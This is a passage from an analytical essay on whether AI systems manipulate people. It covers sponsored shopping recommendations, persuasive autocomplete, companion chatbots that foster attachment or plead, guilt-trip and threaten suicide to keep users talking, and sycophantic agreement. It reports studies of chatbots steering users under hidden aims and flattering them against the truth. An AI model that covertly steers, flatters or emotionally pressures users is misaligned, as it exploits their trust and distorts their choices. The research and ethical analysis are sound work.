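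Automated checks for manipulative language would probably not catch this kind of steering. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. They then ran four existing sets of detection prompts on the conversations. Almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. The strongest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was only 0.14.

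### Shopping assistants

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one e-book to receive from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot also listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not reliably higher than for search. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Results were similar for all five leading models tested.

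The order of the books, the classic nudge, therefore had very little effect here, and nearly all of the effect came from the chatbot's words. It praised the sponsored books and used 67 more words on average to describe them. It also attached more warnings and caveats to the others, or described them flatly. Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored books did, but this is only a correlation because the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random. The chatbot rarely made things up outright, but it often embellished. Only 22.3% of people in this group reported noticing any bias.

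The participants didn't seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar in place of the book, people in the persuasion group kept the book about as often as everyone else. After people learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs was about 5 percentage points lower. This is somewhat reassuring, but a randomly chosen novel that a reader turns out to like is a mild case, and the result might be quite different for a loan.

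Users can resist some of this steering if they know what to ask for, but those who trust the assistant have no reason to ask. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when their operator gently encouraged it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the most effective short request from the user cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

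### Suggested text

A writing assistant can influence opinions without recommending anything. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on disputed issues. Some saw suggestions that favoured one side and could accept them with the tab key. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested finishing the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

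These writers ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, this was true even of the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. So the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect, though people may have paid more attention to the arguments while writing. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and measured only short-term changes.

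Suggested text can also work like a default. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political issues, and an AI model wrote a paragraph from what they supplied. They were asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. Some were no doubt satisfied with it, though others may have left in a sentence they would never have written themselves.

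### What makes an AI nudge manipulative

A conflict of interest doesn't by itself make a nudge manipulative. A mechanic who recommends a repair your car needs isn't manipulating you just because he profits from it. The conflict is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that somebody chose the wording for its effect on sales.

How hard an influence is to resist is also a poor test of manipulation, since a sound argument can be very hard to resist. The subscriber can get past the preselected "Keep my plan" button with one extra click. If the company added ten more screens, it would have what Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) calls a "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. That would be worse than the preselected button, but it would no longer be a nudge, because it would make cancelling much harder. The extra screens would obstruct the customer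 in plain sight.

A hidden objective matters more. People discount what a salesman tells them, but they can't do this if they think they are talking to a neutral adviser. Yet hiding the objective may add little to the influence. In the book experiment, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book even with labels and a warning about the promotion. Some hidden aims also seem fairly innocent. Shen and colleagues gave some of their assistants hidden aims meant to benefit the user, and they treat whether an influence is manipulation as a separate question from whether it is wrong.

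The charge of manipulation seems strongest when an assistant presents itself as helping a person decide but chooses its words to get some other result. By that standard, the preselected button is a weak case, since customers know that a streaming company wants to keep them. "Only 50 cents a day" is a stronger case if the assistant uses it because it has learned that this customer stays when she hears small numbers. The phrase is gentle, accurate and easy to ignore, but it doesn't help her work out whether she watches enough to justify the cost.

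The case is less clear if the same assistant is trying to help her save money and says "$22.50 a visit" because it has learned that large numbers make her cancel. This could still be manipulation on Klenk's account, but the figure happens to show her what she needs to know, and she would probably thank the assistant for it.

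## What is seduction, and can an AI system seduce?

Seduction changes what people want, whereas a default or a frame affects how they choose given what they already want. The main problem for philosophers is to explain why some seduction seems wrong even when nobody uses force or lies. The same problem arises when a chatbot makes someone fond of it.

### Cave's puzzle

Cave begins with a scene from *The Game*, Neil Strauss's book about men who train themselves to pick up women. One of them, Ross Jeffries, is eating in a restaurant where the waitress has no interest in him. He asks her questions that bring back past feelings of attraction. He uses hypnosis and conditioning to tie those feelings to particular gestures, touches and objects, and then to himself. By the end of dinner she is attracted to him.

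Much seduction, in Cave's broad sense, is harmless. For example, someone who thinks a friend would come to want sex if they were closer might arrange for the two of them to do something they both enjoy. Jeffries, by contrast, changes the waitress's motives by a method that bypasses her reason, which Cave calls "unsavory seduction".

*Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* presents a puzzle about why it should be suspect to change people's motives so that they do what you want while also bypassing their reason. Neither is wrong in itself. We change people's motives in this way whenever we argue with them, and foreplay often bypasses reason.

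Cave answers that the combination threatens our capacity to manage our own motives, which most of us value. People can reflect on what moves them and then add a motive, drop one, or give it more or less weight. An argument leaves them free to do this, because they can consider the reason and reject it. Foreplay presumably does too when it heightens a desire they already have and are happy to have. But Jeffries gives the waitress a new desire without giving her anything to consider, or even trying to make her believe anything about him.

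Cave defines bypassing reason narrowly. An influence does this only if it prevents people from changing their motives in response to beliefs that would, if true, give them reasons to change. A suitor who hides his bad habits and pretends to enjoy long stories doesn't bypass reason, because he is supplying apparent reasons. Cave needs this result to answer Sarah Buss, who argues that romantic love usually begins with some manipulation.

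Other moral considerations can outweigh the principle. But it still gives Cave an argument, in *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, against the view that sex is morally unproblematic whenever nobody uses force or fraud or exploits another person's desperation. Some seduction involves none of these, and Cave thinks there is always a moral reason against it.

Cave admits that the account misses some cases. In one, Pat desires Sam but doubts that Sam is good for Pat in the long run, and decides to give up sex with Sam for a month to think it over. Sam dislikes this and one evening charms Pat with smiles, long looks and touches until Pat's arousal overwhelms the resolution. Sam has strengthened a motive Pat already had rather than given Pat a new one, so on this account Sam has done nothing wrong.

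The other case comes from the novel *Story of O*, in which a woman stays at a house where the men demand her submission. She gradually finds submission arousing, and later the sight of a ring worn by the men of the house is enough to change her mind about sex with strangers. She has reasons of a sort at every step, so here too nobody bypasses her reason in Cave's narrow sense. Cave concludes that seduction may be troubling for several reasons.

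Both cases have counterparts in software. A man might decide to stay off a companion app for a month, then receive an unusually tender message from it on the second evening. Or he might become attached to the app over six months of conversations, each of which he had some reason to enjoy.

### Barton's objection

Barton (2017), in *Seduction, Rationality, and Willpower*, argues that no mental capacity is intrinsically rational. If so, we can't explain what Jeffries did wrong by saying he bypassed the rational part of the waitress's mind. Barton also thinks it may be valuable that we can't see how some triggers of attraction work. For example, few people would want a full explanation of why a particular voice attracts them before they let themselves be attracted.

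Barton would assess seduction by its effect on willpower. A seduction that used up someone's capacity to resist would be seriously problematic, while one that raised or lowered a desire without impairing that capacity would need separate assessment. This test works well for people who give in because they are worn out. Its implications for Pat are less clear, because it is hard to say whether Sam used up Pat's willpower or only made the temptation stronger.

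The waitress is a harder case for Barton. Her willpower may be intact, but she has no reason to use it because the new desire feels like her own. Cave may not need a specifically rational capacity either. The argument would still work if people can sometimes think about a motive and drop it, by whatever mental process, and Jeffries's method gives them no chance to.

### Seduction without a victim

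The word "seduce" comes from the Latin for "lead astray", and dictionaries still mention trickery. LaChance Adams, writing on Simone de Beauvoir, thinks that defining seduction this way assumes it is wrong. If seduction only has to create a desire for closeness, it could be consensual, mutual and even ethical. Two people can each try to draw the other in, both aware of it and enjoying it.

Part of what makes this attractive is that both people risk being refused, or caring more than they meant to. It's hard to find a similar shared risk in a relationship with a companion chatbot. The user can become attached, but nobody knows whether the chatbot wants anything, and the company that runs it can alter or withdraw it with no emotional loss of its own.

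### Attraction to a machine

In 2025 Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West introduced the term "anthropomorphic seduction". The University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025) describes it as the allure of human-like qualities in chatbots that have no true human traits. The researchers think this makes chatbots hard to resist, and West warns of "persuasion without moral inhibitions". All three suggest safety ratings like those for films and games.

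Their term covers more than seduction as philosophers understand it. A friendly, fluent manner might lead someone to trust a chatbot's answer to a tax question without making her want anything new. It seems better to speak of seduction only when she comes to want the chatbot's company, or something else she didn't want before.

In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari complain that worries about AI concentrate on subversion and neglect seduction. They found that sexual role-play was the second most common use of ChatGPT in a million interaction logs. They also doubt that people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with something so alluring, especially when many have no alternative. Researchers have since studied AI companionship much more, so the complaint about neglect is less true now.

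A companion chatbot might create attachment by offering several features that human partners rarely combine. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) notes that it responds to what the user says, seems to understand it, approves of it, doesn't judge and is always available. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) describes a more specific technique. Between people, intimacy usually grows when one person confides something and the other accepts it. Chatbots often treat ordinary remarks as brave confessions and then thank the user for trusting them, which supplies both steps.

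People can fall in love with an AI system without looking for an AI partner. Tait (2026) talked to Vera, a 44-year-old woman, for *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," Vera says. She began by using AI for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She found Anthropic's chatbot Claude personable, and in November 2025 she and a customised version of it, called Theodore, declared their love.

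Vera went from indifference to love, which is the change seduction is supposed to produce, but it isn't obvious that anyone seduced her. Being drowned by accident is morally different from being drowned on purpose, and Cave thinks that only someone who means to change your motives can hijack them. By that standard, a company seduces its users if it tunes its assistant to make them attached, but not if the assistant merely turns out to be likeable. If seduction only has to work through attraction, the assistant seduces users in both cases.

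### Affection from a chatbot that says it is an AI

Suppose a companion chatbot begins every conversation with a notice that it is an AI, and then writes "I've missed you". The notice prevents the user from falsely believing that she is talking to a person, but she may still believe that the program missed her.

She may not believe it. If she treats the conversation as fiction, as she would a novel or a game, nobody has deceived her. If she does believe it, whether the company has deceived her depends on what it believes and intends. A company that thinks its product feels nothing but wants her to believe it does is deceiving her in the traditional sense, whatever the notice says. A company without that aim may only be careless.

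Many users seem to be somewhere in between. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who writes, "I know this is an AI, a program", yet worries about what will become of it if he can no longer talk to it. To him "she's real", whether or not she is sentient. Knox and colleagues partly blame "designing for believability", which means getting users to suspend their disbelief that a companion has emotions and desires. It is hard to find a definite false belief in what this user says. He is uncertain about the chatbot's inner life, which is reasonable, but he feels responsible for it anyway.

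Psychologists have known for decades that people can respond socially to a machine even when they know it is a machine. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments from the 1990s in which people who knew they were dealing with computers were still polite to them and applied gender stereotypes to them.

Beliefs can change too. In a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, people talked to an AI model for a month. Those who had a warm, relationship-seeking version ended up about 5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, in their belief that AI systems really are conscious than those who had a cold one. Their sense that AI seems conscious was 11 points higher. A single conversation did not have a significant effect on the belief. So even when people know they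 are talking to an AI, its manner can gradually affect what they think an AI is. (Whether the change made their beliefs less accurate is another matter, since nobody has settled the question.)

Ethicists disagree about how much this matters. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of human-like chatbots. Most of the studies focused on risks such as deception, but some researchers argued that a human-like manner can support users' autonomy and wellbeing.

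An openly artificial companion can therefore deceive people about its feelings, but it can also make them attached without doing so. A company could remove every claim to have feelings and keep the assistant's ability to remember users' troubles, ask about them and reply at any hour, and many people would still find it attractive enough to become attached to.

### What happens when users say goodbye

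People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond to these goodbyes. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then say it was leaving.

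On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation. None of its replies used these tactics, which suggests that companion apps don't have to.

In the first of three experiments, 1,161 American adults talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

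| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?", with a plea to stay | 42 | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user left a question unanswered | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.59 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |

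The last reply, which plays on the fear of missing out, produced more than 14 times as many messages as the friendly goodbye. It kept people in the chat for only about 80 extra seconds, but an app can do this every day.

The promise of one more thing is also the reply that comes closest to saying nothing false. A chatbot that talks to millions of people is wrong to tell one of them that it exists solely for them, but it can easily keep a promise of one more thing. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The plea and the grabbed arm averaged 70 and 74 out of 100. The promise of one more thing averaged 43, no worse than a neutral goodbye at 46, even though people rated it as more manipulative.

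It is unclear whether any of this is seduction. Curiosity explained much of the promise's effect, while enjoyment and guilt did not explain why participants stayed. The pushier replies provoked anger, and some people stayed just long enough to object. When De Freitas and colleagues coded 250 of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving, and 43% had answered politely. In the remaining experiment, the promise worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, and people are unlikely to be attached to a chatbot that soon. These are good experiments on curiosity and politeness, but we can learn little from them about how the same words affect someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year.

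De Freitas's 2026 paper predicts that users who are attached to an AI companion will be more affected when it expresses distress at their leaving. The paper distinguishes our wish for comfort from our wish to give care. A companion that seems distressed appeals to both, because users who leave give up a source of comfort and abandon something that appears to need them. No experiment has yet tested whether attachment strengthens the effect.

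*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) provides some evidence from interviews with 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationships forward. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Such a threat arouses fear and guilt rather than desire, so it isn't seduction, but it would have little force against someone who felt no attachment to the companion.

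### How attached do people become?

In surveys, people who already use companion apps report strong attachment. De Freitas reports that regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. Some users do grieve when a company updates a companion's personality, as *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) also describes. But people who get attached easily may be more likely to become regular users. To find out whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment, researchers have to assign people to different chatbots at random.

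Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set the model's warmth at five levels, from formal and distant to very eager for a relationship, by directly adjusting its internal activity. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. Yet over the month the warm versions produced more attachment:

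- Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher.
- Reliance on the AI was about 3 points higher.
- The wish for AI companionship in future was about 6 points higher.

Moderate warmth had the largest effects, and the warmest version put some people off. The median model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most effective level of warmth. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, which suggests that personal details are not the main source of these effects.

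At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but the warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly overall. More worryingly, 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person shows this pattern. When the conversations are also about personal matters, the estimate is one additional person for every 11.

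Of the trials' findings, this pattern comes closest to what troubles Cave. Enjoyment is the obvious reason to want a companion's company, so if people want it more as they enjoy it less, their desire no longer seems to depend on that reason. But the effects were modest, and wanting something more while liking it less doesn't prove that a person can't reflect on the desire and drop it.

The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this benefit faded. After a month, they had made no detectable difference to loneliness, social connection, anxiety or depression. People assigned emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

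Two other trials also found little effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health. Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it as more human-like reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers didn't assign those attitudes, so these are only correlations.

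In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or by voice, on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have been due to the season. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than freely chosen topics did, but also a little less dependent on the chatbot, which one would not expect if intimacy were the main danger.

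That trial's most quoted result is that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The same limitation applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people.

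Companions also do some people good. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger, apparently because people felt heard. People felt this relief each day for a week, but it didn't build up. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot every day, though participants had briefly met the person first. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse.

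Most participants in the trials were ordinary adults asked to spend a few minutes a day with a chatbot. They poorly represent an isolated teenager who chooses to spend four hours a day with one. The trials show that a warm manner by itself can create some attachment in people who weren't seeking it, but not how strong the attachment becomes in the people most likely to seek it.

### Persuasion, charm and seduction

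People who accept a persuader's reasons should change their minds if those reasons turn out to be bad. Someone persuaded to take an interest in a film because it is supposedly about Iceland should lose that interest on learning that it is about Norway. Desire and attachment don't depend on reasons in this way. Vera might agree with every criticism of her relationship with Theodore and still love him just as much.

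Ordinary charm is closer to seduction, and Sam uses it to seduce. But charm usually makes it more pleasant for people to do something they were going to do anyway. A waiter who jokes with customers may get a bigger tip, but the customers don't leave wanting a new relationship with the waiter. Charm becomes seduction when it gives people a desire they didn't have, or makes them act on one they had decided against. The line between the two isn't sharp, and crossing it isn't always wrong, since people can be happy to have been courted.

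The subscriber's assistant crossed that line some time ago. She signed up to watch television and didn't want a friend. The assistant made her want one, which also gave her a reason to stay. A customer who had never chatted with the assistant would have no such reason to stay if the company sent them the same affectionate reply.

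## Is sycophancy a form of manipulation?

Unlike a seducer, who gives people a new desire, a flatterer tells them what they already want to hear. In Barnhill's example, Cheney flatters Bush to get him to approve particular policies. A chatbot that praises its users doesn't obviously have a goal like this. It might have praised Bush's decision whether he approved the policies or rejected them.

### Giving way on facts and siding with the user

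AI researchers use "sycophancy" for two kinds of behaviour. In factual sycophancy, a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false because the user seems to believe it. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, asking each question twice, the second time with a confident false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician. GPT-4 adopted the false answer in 80% of cases, but the newer GPT-5 did so in only 4%.

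Factual sycophancy leaves the user with a false statement, so we can object to it much as we do to other misinformation. Social sycophancy is harder to assess. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) defines it as general affirmation of users themselves, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's statement but tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

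Social sycophancy doesn't require a false claim. A Reddit user asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o answered that it wasn't, called the intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Many people would reject the verdict. But the other two remarks could both be true, and on their own they would probably still have made the user feel excused.

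Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a definition that covers such cases. They call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

- The user has expressed or implied a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
- The reply shifts towards it, for instance by agreeing, by praising without grounds or by leaving a doubtful assumption unquestioned.
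- The shift makes the reply worse as a guide to the truth, for instance because it leaves out a correction or a relevant alternative.

The praise for six years of loyalty doesn't meet the first condition, because the subscriber only asked a question. But suppose she had written that she had always been a loyal customer and would feel silly leaving now. If the assistant had then praised her loyalty and ignored how rarely she uses the service, its reply would have met all three conditions.

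### Why training rewards agreement

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies that score well. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

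The tendency in the data can be small. Celebi and colleagues describe research by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed about 15,000 such comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs made a reply about 6% more likely to win. Training can amplify this slight preference. If several replies are otherwise about equally good, a small bonus for agreement is enough to rank the agreeable one first every time.

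The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users had complained that the model validated obviously incorrect claims and reinforced worrying beliefs (Jittham, 2026, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*). OpenAI acknowledged the problem and released a correction within weeks. According to OpenAI's explanation, as summarised in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026), human raters had rewarded cheerful, supportive answers that avoided confrontation, and the reward model had learned to score such answers higher.

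### AI models compared with human advisers

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a more common behavior. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including an earlier version of GPT-4o, on three sets of messages. For each set, they measured how often the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Messages | AI models, on average | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for personal advice | 87% | 39% |
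| Reddit posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful conduct, such as lying or forging a signature | 47% | Not measured |

The human answers to the requests for advice came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments. The second row shows 0% because the researchers chose posts whose authors the community had blamed.

The paper's headline result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", a gap measured in percentage points. Most readers would take it as a relative increase, which would raise the human rate of 39% to about 58%. The preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the counts for each model. On requests for advice, the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94%, and on average they affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. The figure of 49 is probably the average of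 the study's three main results, 48, 51 and 47.

The rates for advice and harmful conduct leave out replies that were neutral or only implicitly affirming, which made up the majority. Across all replies to requests for advice, GPT-5 explicitly affirmed the user in 39%, while human advisers did so in 12%. Nearly all the models still affirmed users more often than people did, but explicit affirmation was less common than those rates suggest. Columnists and strangers on Reddit may also be blunter than the friends people usually ask for advice.

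GPT-5 did well on tests of factual sycophancy but not on this one. When it gave a clear reply to a request for advice, it affirmed the user 91% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. So a model that has learned to resist a physician's confident medical errors can still side with almost anyone who describes a quarrel.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed these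 ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one. People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions.

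One possible reason is that the sycophantic chatbot kept attention on the user. Fewer than a tenth of its messages raised the other person's point of view, and it mentioned other people less often than the critical chatbot did. It could have done this without saying anything false, by talking about the user's feelings and reasons.

However, the experiments compared approval with disapproval, not with balanced advice. In the live conversations, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. They had chosen conflicts in which either person might have a point, so the second chatbot was biased too. Some of the difference in results must therefore come from the disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and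 explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral chatbot, which offers several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of its five studies add one that challenges the user. All the chatbots had the same instructions about tone. The paper finds that agreement from an AI can change how people experience one another, as well as how they judge a quarrel.

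### Sycophantic or complacent?

Human sycophants flatter important people to gain an advantage. Germani and Spitale argue that language models can't be sycophants, because they have no interests and no concept of an advantage. They prefer to call models "complacent", meaning that models tend to go along with what users say because their training data, rewards and design favour agreement over correction. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that sycophancy is supposed to win people's approval, but that researchers had hardly ever asked people how they perceived it. For studies that don't ask, they suggest a plainer term such as "agreeableness bias".

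Some experimental evidence supports the view that models aren't trying to please anyone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave recent GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models factual questions along with a user's mistaken belief. They told the model in some cases that the user would see its answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The false belief shifted the models towards the wrong answer by about the same amount either way. The models also deferred more often to apparently reliable sources, such as experts and reference works, than to users. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy arises when a model gives the user's word too much weight as evidence.

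This result counts against the idea that models agree as a strategy, but it doesn't rule out that they learned to agree because agreement won approval. A child rewarded for agreeing with adults may keep doing so when no adult is listening. The experiment also concerned factual questions, so its result may not apply to praise.

"Complacent" describes a model that lets a mistake pass better than one that volunteers compliments. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a user who told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT accepted every suspicion the user had and said it was amazed by the user's bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things. ChatGPT was complacent in not questioning the suspicions, but the word fits less well for the praise, which the user hadn't asked for.

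Germani and Spitale are mainly concerned with who is to blame. Well-meaning developers can produce an agreeable model by accident, while others may notice that agreement keeps people using the product and decide to exploit it. Germani and Spitale say that in the second case the people at the company are sycophants and the model is their instrument. This seems right, and it lets us ask whether users are being manipulated without first settling what intentions, if any, a model has.

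### Whose goal does agreement serve?

Manipulators usually steer people towards something the manipulator wants. Suppose the subscriber tells the assistant that she is leaning towards cancelling. A thoroughly sycophantic assistant would call that sensible, even though the company would lose $15 a month if she cancelled. If she were leaning towards staying, it would call that sensible instead. Her own opinion determines the reply, so it is hard to say that the assistant has steered her towards either choice.

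But the influencer's goal may have nothing to do with the opinion. A courtier who agrees with everything the king says may not care what the king believes about taxes or war. He wants to stay at court, and we would still say that he manipulates the king. A company that keeps a flattering assistant because flattered users come back is similar. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had received a sycophantic reply rated themselves about 13% more likely to use the AI again for similar questions, which a company would want whatever those people decided about their quarrels.

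Sycophancy can also change where users' opinions end up, because people often ask for advice when they are unsure, and agreement can make them more confident without giving them any evidence. For example, you might think there is an even chance that you were right in an argument. If a frank friend sides with people 80% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, her agreement should make you 80% confident. If a chatbot sides with 90% of people whether they are right or wrong, its agreement is not evidence, and you should stay at 50%. If you treat the chatbot like the friend, you gain 30 points of confidence for no reason. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly argues that evidence chosen to fit people's existing ideas can make them more certain without bringing them closer to the truth.

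People do seem to make this mistake. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", about as often as others said this of the critical one. In the experiment with labelled replies, the adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw it as more objective. On Noggle's early account, this looks like trickery if the company intends it, because users give weight to something that has no bearing on whether they were right.

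Agreement can also be selective. The streaming company could let its assistant agree with customers who lean towards staying and reason carefully with those who lean towards leaving. Each reply might be accurate, and a customer who saw only her own conversation would notice nothing odd. But the assistant would be steering customers in the ordinary sense. Outsiders could test for this by posing as customers with the same facts but opposite leanings and comparing the replies.

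Sycophancy isn't always manipulation. If a model agrees with everybody equally, and its makers neither want this nor gain from it, the model is a poor adviser but probably not a manipulative one. It would still be manipulative on accounts such as Klenk's, on which carelessness about reasons is enough. The case for calling sycophancy manipulation is much stronger when a company knows that unearned agreement brings people back and keeps the behavior for that reason.

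### Encouragement, flattery and seduction

Li and colleagues stress that warmth, empathy and agreement are sycophantic only when they make the reply a worse guide to the truth. For example, it is appropriate to tell a grieving man that his anger is understandable, but it would be sycophantic to tell him, because he is angry, that his sister must have cheated him over the will.

Deserved encouragement depends on what the person has done. If a student raises her mark from 40 to 55, a teacher can truthfully praise the improvement while explaining that she still hasn't passed. The student learns something from the praise, because the teacher wouldn't have given it if her mark had stayed at 40. The congratulations on six years with the streaming service are just as accurate, but the subscriber would have received something similar however little she watched.

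Some users value validation even when nobody challenges them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about ChatGPT, found that about 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed serious concerns. One user discussed an article about a woman going through a divorce who had found ChatGPT helpful although it only flattered her. Perhaps she already had plenty of people telling her what she had done wrong. The same replies could harm someone deciding whether to leave a marriage who wanted an outside opinion.

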